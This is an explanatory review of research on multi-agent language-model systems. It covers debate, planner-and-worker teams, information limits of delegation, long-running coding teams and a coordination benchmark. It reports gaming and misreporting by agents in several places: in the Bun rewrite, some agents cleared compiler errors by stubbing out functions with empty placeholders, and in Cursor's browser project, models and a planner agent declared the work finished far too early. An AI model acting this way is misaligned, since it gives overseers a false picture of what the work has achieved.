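Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates among models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and analysed 3,211 failed debates. Across all their debates, a minority with the correct answer lost in 13.5% and changed the group's answer in 5.8%. Teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three.

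However, their figures are better than this suggests. A simple vote would have overruled all of those minorities, and on five of the six question sets, the final answer was right more often than the first majority answer. The exception was ethical judgement, where accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. No agents revised their answers alone for comparison, so the gains may have come from a second chance to answer rather than from the discussion.

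Letting agents look up documents as evidence helped more than any other change. The failure rate on questions that combine several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%.

### Checks made by the world

Evidence from outside the models, such as the result of running code against a test, can catch errors that all of them share. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter coding model write eight programs for each task, then used the tests supplied with the task to choose one. On four sets of tasks, this method matched or beat a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

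A compressed version of the small model chose less well among its programs when it had to write its own tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, it scored 53.5% with 50 attempts and its own tests, compared with 67.9% with the supplied ones. Its tests often failed to separate right programs from wrong ones. Tests also can't help when every program is wrong, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, 500 attempts produced no right program for 57% of the tasks.

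Outside checks can also be difficult or unsafe. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose failures in cloud services. Testing a diagnosis there means changing a live system, so a team can't keep trying answers until one works. Even Gemini 3 Flash, a strong model, found the right cause in at least one run for 89% of cases, but in most runs for only 74%.

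## One model plans and others carry out the steps

MetaGPT follows the same order of work for every request. That doesn't suit jobs such as tracing a fault or researching a company, where each result affects what to do next. Many newer teams of agents therefore let one agent, the planner, decide the order. It divides the task, gives each part to another agent (a worker), reads the worker's report and decides on the next step. Papers often call the planner an orchestrator and the workers sub-agents.

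Having one model plan and others carry out the steps looks promising for weak models, because each worker has a small job and little to read. However, the planner still has to understand the whole task.

### How delegation works

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple team of this kind. The planner analyses the question and writes a plan. It can then call three workers: one searches the web, one writes and runs Python code, and one reads attached files. Each worker receives only its standing instructions and a short description of the subtask. It replies once and keeps no memory of the job.

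A program keeps a record of the planner's analysis, the subgoals, the steps so far and a brief summary of each result. Before each decision, the program writes the planner a new prompt from this record, so the planner doesn't have to reread every web page. Workers can't read the record or talk to one another. When the planner judges it has enough information, it writes the final answer.

One test question was to name the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, a small model wrongly answered the Tower of London. With a search worker, the same model got nothing from its first three searches, then reworded the query and found that the performer was Danko Jones, a band from Toronto. A fifth search found the castle, Casa Loma. The worker only had to run the searches, while the planner had to work out that it needed to find the city before the castle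 and reword the failed query.

In a more flexible design, the planner creates each worker when it needs one. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a worker by four things: an instruction that includes the criteria for success, the context the worker will read, the tools it may use, and the model that runs it. The planner can then give an easy subtask to a cheap model and a hard one to a better model. The planner also has to choose the context well, since a worker can't use a fact that was left out.

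### Small models against a larger one

Żywot and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters (1.7B, 8B and 32B). Two of their five tests, GAIA and MuSiQue, depend heavily on tools. MuSiQue's questions require several linked facts. The other tests were AIME, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first. The table gives scores with reasoning switched on, though in the team it was on only for the planner.

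| System | GAIA | MuSiQue | AIME | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model alone, no tools | 8.5% | 6.0% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 1.5% |
| 8B model alone, with tools | 21.8% | 13.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 3.0% |
| 8B planner with 8B workers | 23.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 4.0% |
| 32B model alone, with tools | 23.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 60.1% | 6.5% |

The team of 8B models matched a 32B model on GAIA and beat it on AIME. But a single 8B model with the same tools almost matched the 32B model on GAIA. The team answered two more of the 165 GAIA questions than the single 8B model did, and two more of the 200 on MuSiQue. Nearly all of the improvement on these two tests, which depend most on tools, therefore came from the tools.

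The larger gain on AIME didn't come from workers either. When the planner reasoned, it never called a worker, so the "team" was a single agent. The gain seems to have come from the shared record. Without it, the score fell to 36.7%, the same as the 8B model scored when it reasoned alone without tools. Since no worker contributed, the record must have held mainly the planner's own analysis of the problem. A single agent could write such notes and then use them to solve the problem, but Żywot and colleagues did not test this. The team's lead over the 32B model may also be partly luck, since AIME has only 60 problems and the lead was six.

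Calls to workers also fell on GPQA, from 72 to 5, when the planner reasoned. Tools had lowered the 8B model's score on these questions, because bad search results sometimes led it to give wrong answers where it would have been correct without them. The team of models mostly avoided this by not searching.

Reasoning before acting mattered more than having workers. With reasoning switched off for both the planner and the workers, the team scored 12.7% on GAIA, less than the 15.2% that the 8B model scored alone with tools. Switching on reasoning only for the workers raised the team's score to just 15.8%. On a GAIA question about what a character says in an online video, the planner without reasoning requested a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it searched the web once and found the line.

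### How far the planner limits the team

Worker size made little difference when the planner reasoned. An 8B planner scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7B workers, 23.0% with 8B workers and 23.6% with 32B workers, a difference of one question. When the planner didn't reason, the scores for the same worker sizes were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits the team's performance.

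Simple arithmetic shows why this is likely. Suppose a planner divides a task correctly with probability d, and workers then complete each of k subtasks with probability w:

success = d × wᵏ

With five subtasks and w = 0.8, a planner that is right 90% of the time gives the team a 29% chance of success, and one that is right 20% of the time gives it a 7% chance. If votes and retries raise w to 0.99, these chances rise to 86% and 19%. Extra workers can bring the team's chance of success close to d but never above it. A real planner can revise a bad plan when workers report back, but seeing what went wrong takes much the same ability as making a good plan.

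In Żywot and colleagues' experiment, however, a larger planner was not clearly better. When every agent used reasoning, teams led by the 32B model scored between 21.2% and 23.6% on GAIA, while an 8B planner with 8B workers scored 24.8%. They tested no planner smaller than 8B. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that manage buildings, covers a wider range of models, from small open ones to commercial ones, in 25 pairings of planners and specialist workers. Accuracy depended mainly on the planner, and small specialists did nearly as well as large ones under a strong planner.

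Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are scattered across many websites. They paired a stronger and a weaker model from each of three companies and tried both arrangements.

| Models | Strong planner, weak workers | Weak planner, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
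| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

Each gap is only two to five questions out of 100, but strong workers did better in all three comparisons. The studies' results probably differ because their workers do different jobs. A worker in Żywot and colleagues' team answers one narrow request, while a worker in Kim and colleagues' team takes up to three actions of its own in each round and has to decide where to look and what to believe. Whichever agent makes the hard decisions therefore limits the team, so moving those decisions from the planner to the workers doesn't help if every member is weak.

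### What messages lose

Delegation also loses information, because agents have to compress what they know into messages. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue mathematically that if agents made perfect use of everything they read, this compression could hurt but never help.

Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent could read, and M the messages that a team makes out of C. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the team makes M from C alone, M can't contain anything about the answer that C lacks:

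I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose a question has 16 equally likely answers, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A reader of the full documents can rule out all but two, leaving 1 bit. A worker's summary omits a date, so someone who reads only the summary can rule out all but four, leaving 2 bits. The best guess is right half the time from the documents but only a quarter of the time from the summary.

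The same holds for error rates in general. Someone with the full context can always write the message and then do whatever its reader would have done, so they never have to do worse than the reader. They may do better by using details the message left out.

The proof is sound, but it compares the best possible readers. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that language models miss things in long or confusing texts. If a model effectively reads only a damaged version of C, the inequality no longer shows that this version is more informative than M, and a good summary may be more useful to the model than the full text. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this. In their study, single agents failed to use something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for planner-led teams.

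The argument also assumes that all the information is available at the start. A worker that searches the web brings back facts that were not in C. One agent could run the same searches, but it would then have a longer history to read.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the effort needed to work something out. The number 3,233 already determines its two prime factors, so a message containing "53 and 61" adds no information in the mathematical sense. It still helps a reader who can't find the factors. Much of what a worker does helps in this way.

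All three gaps are probably wider for weak models. CodeLlama, for instance, lost earlier parts of the conversation in nearly half of its ChatDev runs, while a larger model almost never did. The inequality is therefore least informative about teams of weak models. But a model that reads badly may also write bad summaries, so poor reading alone isn't enough reason to use a team.

### One agent and a team with the same budget

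Tran and Kiela tested their argument with four models: Qwen3-30B, a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from MuSiQue and a similar set called FRAMES. The agents had no tools, so no worker could bring in new information. Each system had a limit on thinking tokens (the text a model writes while reasoning), and the members of a team shared one limit.

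They tried five kinds of team. The closest to a single agent is a sequence, in which a planner lists the steps, each worker does one step after reading the earlier outputs, and a final agent extracts the answer. The table gives averages over the four models and both sets of questions. It includes debate because that was usually the best team.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner and workers in sequence | Debate |
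|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, which leaves room for a few sentences of reasoning. Most of that lead came from the Gemini models, where debate averaged 45.6% and the single agent 31.8%. On the two open models, debate averaged 28.4% and the single agent 26.3%. The limit is only a guide for Gemini models, which can exceed it. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 thinking tokens per question when it worked alone and 317 when it debated itself, so the budgets at this limit were not equal in practice.

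At the higher limits the mismatch also favours the teams, because single agents tended to stop early. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3-30B working alone used about 1,300 per question on FRAMES and scored 26.3%. In debate it used about 4,100 and scored 24.0%.

The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, which scored 47.0% on MuSiQue in debate and 41.9% alone with a limit of 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap.

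Tran and Kiela also compared which of 1,175 MuSiQue questions each system got right. Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone was right on 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team was right on 72 that the single agent missed. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The theory predicts such losses, but they explain fewer than a fifth of the cases. More often, the team never wrote down the right answer. It considered about twice as many names as the single agent and drifted away from the conditions in the question.

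One experiment imitated an agent that reads badly by damaging Qwen3-30B's reasoning before it wrote its answer. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. At 70%, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. The single agent stayed ahead when up to 30 irrelevant sentences were added. Replacing 70% of the tokens is an extreme case, and the test favored the team because its workers still passed on short, undamaged outputs.

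### Five designs on six kinds of work

Tran and Kiela's agents answered questions from memory, whereas Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested teams on tasks that require repeated tool use. They compared a single agent with three agents working separately, three agents that debate, a planner with three workers, and a planner whose three workers also talk to each other. The nine models ranged from small commercial ones, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to GPT-5. The table compares the average single agent with the average planner and its workers.

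| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Planner and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding scattered facts on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
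| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

The runs show why finance and PlanCraft differ so much. To judge the effect of a merger, one worker can read the news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can assess the likely effect on its operations. They can work at the same time, and the planner combines their findings. A single agent that went through the same sources one at a time covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three moves: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A planner gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different workers, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory, and the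 messages between them used up effort that the task needed.

The best result for planners and workers in any of these studies is on Finance Agent, but it may be partly due to extra computation. Kim and colleagues state that every design had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 per task, but their figures for successes per token imply very different totals. The last column below shows these implied totals, calculated by dividing each design's success rate by its successes per token.

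| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Implied tokens per task (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Three separate agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| Three debating agents | 47.7% | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Planner and three workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 3.1 |
| Planner and three workers who also talk to each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 4.8 |

The settings listed in the paper also allowed the team more actions. A single agent could take at most 10, while three workers could take three each in up to five rounds, or 45 in all. Part of the 80.8% gain may therefore come from letting the team look at more sources. The losses on PlanCraft and Terminal-Bench are harder to attribute to unequal budgets, since the team did worse there despite any extra budget it had.

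The factors by which teams amplified errors, 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for those under a planner, are estimates from run records of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Failure rates differed far less. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. A program joined the separate agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so this result doesn't count against voting.

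### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' threshold of about 45%, above which extra agents tend to hurt, comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In that model the benefit of extra agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below that.

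Falling returns are plausible, because an agent that already succeeds most of the time has less to gain. Kim and colleagues call falling returns their most robust finding. The term that measures them has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, so chance alone would rarely produce such a result. But when the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks, the p-value rises to 0.105, which is too high to rule out chance. The result that passes their strictest check is that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does well.

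The averages also have exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Debating agents beat the single agent by 66.4% to 62.9% on WorkBench, which is well above the threshold, and a planner with workers did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, which is well below it. The kind of task seems to be a better guide to whether multiple agents will help.

Measurements of coordination add little to the statistical model's predictions. A version that uses only the language models' general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R² = 0.360). Adding efficiency, message counts, error factors and the other measurements raises this to 37.3%. Kim and colleagues report that the full model predicts the best design for 87% of held-out cases on familiar benchmarks, but that it predicts success rates poorly on a benchmark that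 was not used to fit it.

### What a team costs to run

Each message uses tokens, and the number of messages can grow faster than the team. Kim and colleagues estimate the total turns for n agents as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724. For ten agents this gives about 157 turns, 22 times as many as their single agent took. The estimate is based on a few averages, and the design matters as much as the number of agents. Three agents took 11.4 turns when they worked separately and 26.1 when they debated. Kim and colleagues also cite a figure from Anthropic that agents use 15 times more tokens, but don't say what the agents are being compared with.

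Delegation can also reduce token use. The 8B team in Żywot and colleagues' study used between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens per question, while the 8B model working alone with tools and reasoning used 19,500. The single agent had to reread its whole history at every turn. If each of ten searches returns 1,000 tokens, an agent that rereads all earlier results before each new search reads 45,000 tokens of old results. If ten workers each read one result and send the planner a 100-token summary, the workers read 10,000 tokens and the planner rereads 4,500.

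The saving comes from the summaries, and a single agent can summarise its own history. Żywot and colleagues' single agent didn't, so their comparison doesn't show whether separate workers were needed. When the researchers removed the shared record, the team's score on MuSiQue rose from 14.0% to 18.0%, which suggests that the summaries sometimes left out facts that later steps needed.

### Whether weak models gain the most

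Tran and Kiela cite Kim and colleagues as evidence that teams help most when the model is weaker or the task harder. Some of the results fit this claim. On Finance Agent, adding a planner with workers raised the average score from 28% to 74% for Google's models, from 28% to 64% for Anthropic's, and from 47% to 79% for OpenAI's. These figures are rough, because the three team scores average 72%, while the paper reports 63.1% across all nine models. In a separate test of team size, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size.

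Kim and colleagues later ran three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 completed 45% of the tasks alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates these gains, but the two models that scored lower alone gained more. All three had the same score for general ability, so this is evidence about hard tasks rather than weak models.

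Other results don't fit the idea that coordination helps weaker models more. If it did, the statistical model should show coordination's effects changing with the models' general ability, but none of the terms that test for this was significant. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the lowest-scoring model, Qwen3-30B, generally did no better in a team once it had more than 100 thinking tokens, while the highest-scoring model gained from debate.

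Even the models that gained most on Finance Agent completed more than a quarter of its tasks alone, so they were not weak at that work. The 8B model on HLE is a better example of a weak model, because it answered only 3.0% of the questions correctly when it worked alone with tools. With a planner and three workers, it answered 4.0% correctly, or two more questions out of 200.

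## Large teams on tasks that take hours or days

Most of the teams described so far had a handful of agents and worked on tasks that take a person minutes or a few hours. Developers have since run much larger teams for days at a time, and some have produced software that would take human engineers months. The most impressive results come from frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. These results show that a team can extend what a competent agent does, but they don't show that weak models can become competent by working as a team.

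In 2024, Qian and colleagues, who had built ChatDev, connected more than a thousand agents in a network called MacNet, where agents passed drafts along the links for others to criticise and revise. As the network grew, quality followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. The tasks were exam questions, short programs and short pieces of writing, which a single agent could attempt in one reply.

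### Two agents that share notes

BrowseComp is a set of questions with short answers that take long searches across many websites to find. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each question to two agents running the same model, which searched separately but shared notes. When an agent's recent history reached a set length, a small model trained for this compressed it into a note on what the agent had established, tried and ruled out. The other agent could read the note and ask for details, which the small model looked up in the full record. Neither agent was in charge, and the team's final answer came from whichever agent reported more confidence.

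The table compares this with one agent and with two designs that have a lead agent. In the simpler design, the lead agent divides the question once, two workers search, and the lead agent combines their reports. The other copies the "swarm" of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its lead agent creates workers when it needs them, writes their instructions, and can plan again after each report.

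| System | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BrowseComp | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, HLE | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 36.0% | 34.0% | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| Lead agent, one division of the task | 44.5% | 32.2% | 59.0% | 43.5% |
| Kimi-style swarm | 45.2% | 31.5% | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentFugue | 50.0% | 41.0% | 71.2% | 49.5% |

Each score comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but AgentFugue's gains of 14 and 15 points on BrowseComp are too large for that. The swarm helped Qwen on BrowseComp but not DeepSeek. This comparison doesn't test Kimi K2.5's own swarm, because Kimi K2.5 is a stronger model (60.6% alone on BrowseComp) and may delegate better.

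The teams also had more computation than the single agent, since each member had a full budget. If two separate attempts are each right 36% of the time and err independently, at least one of them is right 59% of the time. Choosing well between two such attempts could therefore reach 50% without shared notes. However, Hu and colleagues found that the average agent became more accurate as a team of Qwen copies grew, up to about five members, and separate attempts can't explain this increase.

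One example shows how the notes help. Three agents had to find the founding year of a 19th-century shop in Shanghai. One agent had rejected six shops, recorded the reason for each, and noted that a shop selling foreign cloth seemed like the right kind to look for. A second agent read this, searched for such a shop and found the right year, 1853, but the other two agents never found it.

The notes can also mislead agents. Another question asked for a building that met eight conditions. Agents had noted that a former prison in Texas failed several of them, but also that it was the only confirmed match for one unusual clue. An agent that read these notes gave the prison as its answer, with 65% confidence, and explained away the failed conditions.

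Neither model in the table is weak at this work. Alone, Qwen scored about the same on BrowseComp as Claude Opus 4.5 (37.0%), Anthropic's most capable model in late 2025. An older research agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.8%, and a team of those agents would have been a much better test of weak members. When Hu and colleagues mixed models, the weaker ones improved the most, by more than ten points, but they did so by reading stronger teammates' notes.

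### A day of research engineering

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AiScientist, a team of agents, on jobs that last up to 24 hours. A lead agent works with specialists that read the paper, rank the tasks, write the code and run experiments. The specialists record their work in shared files, and the lead agent reads only short summaries and an index of the files. On PaperBench, an agent reads a published machine-learning paper and tries to reproduce its results from scratch, and a grading model awards partial credit for each piece that works.

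The team scored 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5, an open model. The best single-agent set-ups scored 20.6% and 22.6% with the same models and time limit. Extra spending doesn't explain the gain. With GLM-5, a single agent designed to keep working for longer cost $54.90 per task and scored 22.4%, while the team cost $12.20. The GLM-5 team also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model, which scored 29.5% in OpenAI's own coding harness.

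The gain seems to come more from the shared files than from the division into roles, and a single agent could keep similar files. Removing the files lowered the team's PaperBench score by 6.4 points, more than half of its lead over a single agent with either model. On a set of machine-learning competitions, it lowered the share in which the team won a medal from 81.8% to 50%.

PaperBench also gives a rough idea of how much a team adds where its members are weakest. Across 20 papers and two models, the best single agent scored below 10% in six cases. AiScientist raised five of these scores by 2 to 9 points, with none reaching 18%, and raised the sixth from 7% to 32%. The team therefore remained weak in most of these cases, though these are individual runs and luck could account for some of the differences.

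### A compiler, a browser and a rewrite

The projects that attracted the most attention were large pieces of software. Their developers wanted to find out how much a team of models could build, so they made few controlled comparisons.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a two-week run at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each copy claimed a task by creating a small file, did the work, merged it into the shared code and then started a new session with no memory of the last one. There was no planner, so each agent usually took the next most obvious problem. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of most standard test suites.

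The compiler still had serious shortcomings. It relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not get the agents to fix several of the remaining faults.

Much of the coordination came from Carlini, who spent most of his effort on the tests the agents used to check their progress. With hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. They couldn't find a way to divide the work, so Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in a small group of files,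 and different agents could work on different groups.

He reports no run by a single copy of Opus 4.6. But since each session started fresh and passed on only files, one agent could in principle have worked through the same sessions one after another, taking about 32 weeks instead of two. Changing the model made a more fundamental difference. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and earlier models in the series could barely produce a working compiler.

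Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried to build a web browser, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Lin first asked Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and kept telling it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the work and repeatedly declared success far too early. With GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, an early version of the harness produced a simple browser that couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Lin judged that a complete engine would take one agent far too long.

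In the first team, agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file. They held their claims for too long or failed to release them, so 20 agents got through about as much work as one to three would. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents also avoided difficult tasks because nobody was responsible for the whole project. Having one agent plan, assign, review and merge everything also failed. That agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too soon.

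In the design that worked, a main planner creates tasks and hands whole areas of the project to sub-planners, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that assigned the task. The system ran for about a week without human help and wrote more than a million lines of code. The project's developer told the software blogger Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026).

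People did intervene between runs. Lin blames the original instructions for the first simple browser's architecture, which could not be extended into a full browser. He and his colleagues rewrote the instructions as the project went on, and added time limits when the agents ignored speed. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, a version trained specifically for programming.

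The third project has the clearest result. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the Zig language. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies working at once, translated it in 11 days into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports a cost of roughly $165,000. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the rewritten version passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms before he merged it.

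The plan came mainly from Sumner. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, tried the method on three files, and then applied it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for errors, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translating agent's reasoning. They caught errors that the Rust compiler had accepted, such as code that would free the same memory twice.

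When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a program divided them among the agents. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders instead of correcting the code, until Sumner changed the instructions. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the process.

The Bun project is closer to METR's thousand one-hour maths problems than to its example of a single long task. The original program specified what every file should do, and a test suite with about a million checks showed when the copy did something else. This project also has no single-agent run for comparison. If all 64 agents worked throughout, one agent would need almost two years to do the same amount of work, so the team made the project practical. But we learn little from this about what each agent could do, except that it could already translate difficult code.

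Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, draws a related lesson from a review of Carlini's compiler by Chris Lattner, the creator of the compiler framework LLVM. The lesson is that a project's design and long-term care matter more as AI automates writing code. People still did some of that work in all three projects.

### Coordination as a separate skill

Programmers can often work on different files without talking, but other jobs require two people to act together, or one soon after the other. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of coordination with ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, trade, make tools and fight. Agents earn some rewards through ordinary progress, and others only by acting on the same target in the same turn or by finishing, within a few turns, what a teammate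 started.

Thirteen models each played in a team of three copies of itself. On the hardest of three settings, the teams earned an average of 6.2% of the possible reward. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 15.4%, while three of the researchers playing as a team earned 22.1% in a single session. The table shows results for selected models on that setting.

| Model | Ordinary progress | Coordination | Total |
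|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.4 was second best at ordinary progress but coordinated worse than a much smaller Gemma model. Tessera and colleagues conclude that coordination limits performance separately from individual skill. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score for ordinary progress fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%, which supports their conclusion. Gemini's messages were also more likely than Gemma's to settle when each agent should act.

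The separation is less clear across the 12 models other than GPT-5.4, where the correlation between the two scores is 0.94. Including GPT-5.4 lowers it to 0.71. So a competent model can be bad at coordination, but the weak models in this test were generally bad at both. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the clearest example of a weak model in a team that has to plan for itself, achieved almost nothing.

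Six teams of different models scored an average of 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models did when playing with copies of themselves, although their ordinary progress was 1.1 points higher. Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8% for coordination when it had instructions about the joint tasks and hints during play, but only 0.7% when it knew just the rules of the underlying game. These results come from one game and may not carry over to office or software work, where agents rarely have to act at the same instant.

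### What the members could do alone

The table sets the cases side by side. A dash means that the developers reported no run by a single agent.

| Case | Member model and its result alone | Agents | Who made the plan | What checked the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFugue | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 36.0%; DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 56.2% (BrowseComp) | 2 | Each agent for itself | Nothing outside the team | 50.0%; 71.2% |
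| Kimi-style swarm | The same | 2 | Lead agent | Nothing outside the team | 45.2%; 56.2% |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash, 20.6%; GLM-5, 22.6% (PaperBench) | A lead agent and several specialists | The team | Running the experiments | 30.5%; 33.7% |
| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6, — | 16 | Each agent chose tasks; a person divided the hardest part | Tests written or collected by a person; GCC | Builds Linux, with gaps |
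| Cursor's browser | Opus 4.5 failed; GPT-5.1 and 5.2 built a simple version with an early harness | Up to about 2,000 | Planner agents, with instructions that people revised | Running the code; planners read reports | "Kind of works" |
| Bun | Claude Fable 5, — | Up to 64 | An engineer with Claude | Two reviewers per change, compiler, existing tests | Passed all tests; in use as a preview |
| ALEM | 13 models, which did better in a single-agent comparison | 3 | The agents, given the rules | The game | 6.2% on average |

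The compiler, browser and Bun projects all used frontier models. Working alone, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The models in AgentFugue and AiScientist were smaller or cheaper, but each could complete at least a fifth of the work alone, so they were not weak in the sense used here.

So none of these teams meets the full test, which requires a team whose members score near zero alone to make its own plan and finish a long task. Each of the nearest cases lacks one of these elements. The members of MAKER could not finish a million steps alone, but the researchers supplied the strategy. The Llama team in ALEM had weak members and had to plan for itself, but it failed. Cursor's team planned its own work after a single agent had failed, but that agent was Opus 4.5, and the team used other models, which were among the strongest available.

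A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a model that completes 1% or 2% of BrowseComp or PaperBench alone, let copies of it organise themselves with shared notes and a large budget, and compare the result with the same number of separate attempts.

### Whether general ability could first appear in a network

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might first appear across a network of agents rather than in a single one. One agent might search well, another write code and another handle money, and together they could do work that none could do alone. They argue this partly because a company may find it cheaper to combine specialised agents than to use one very capable model for everything.

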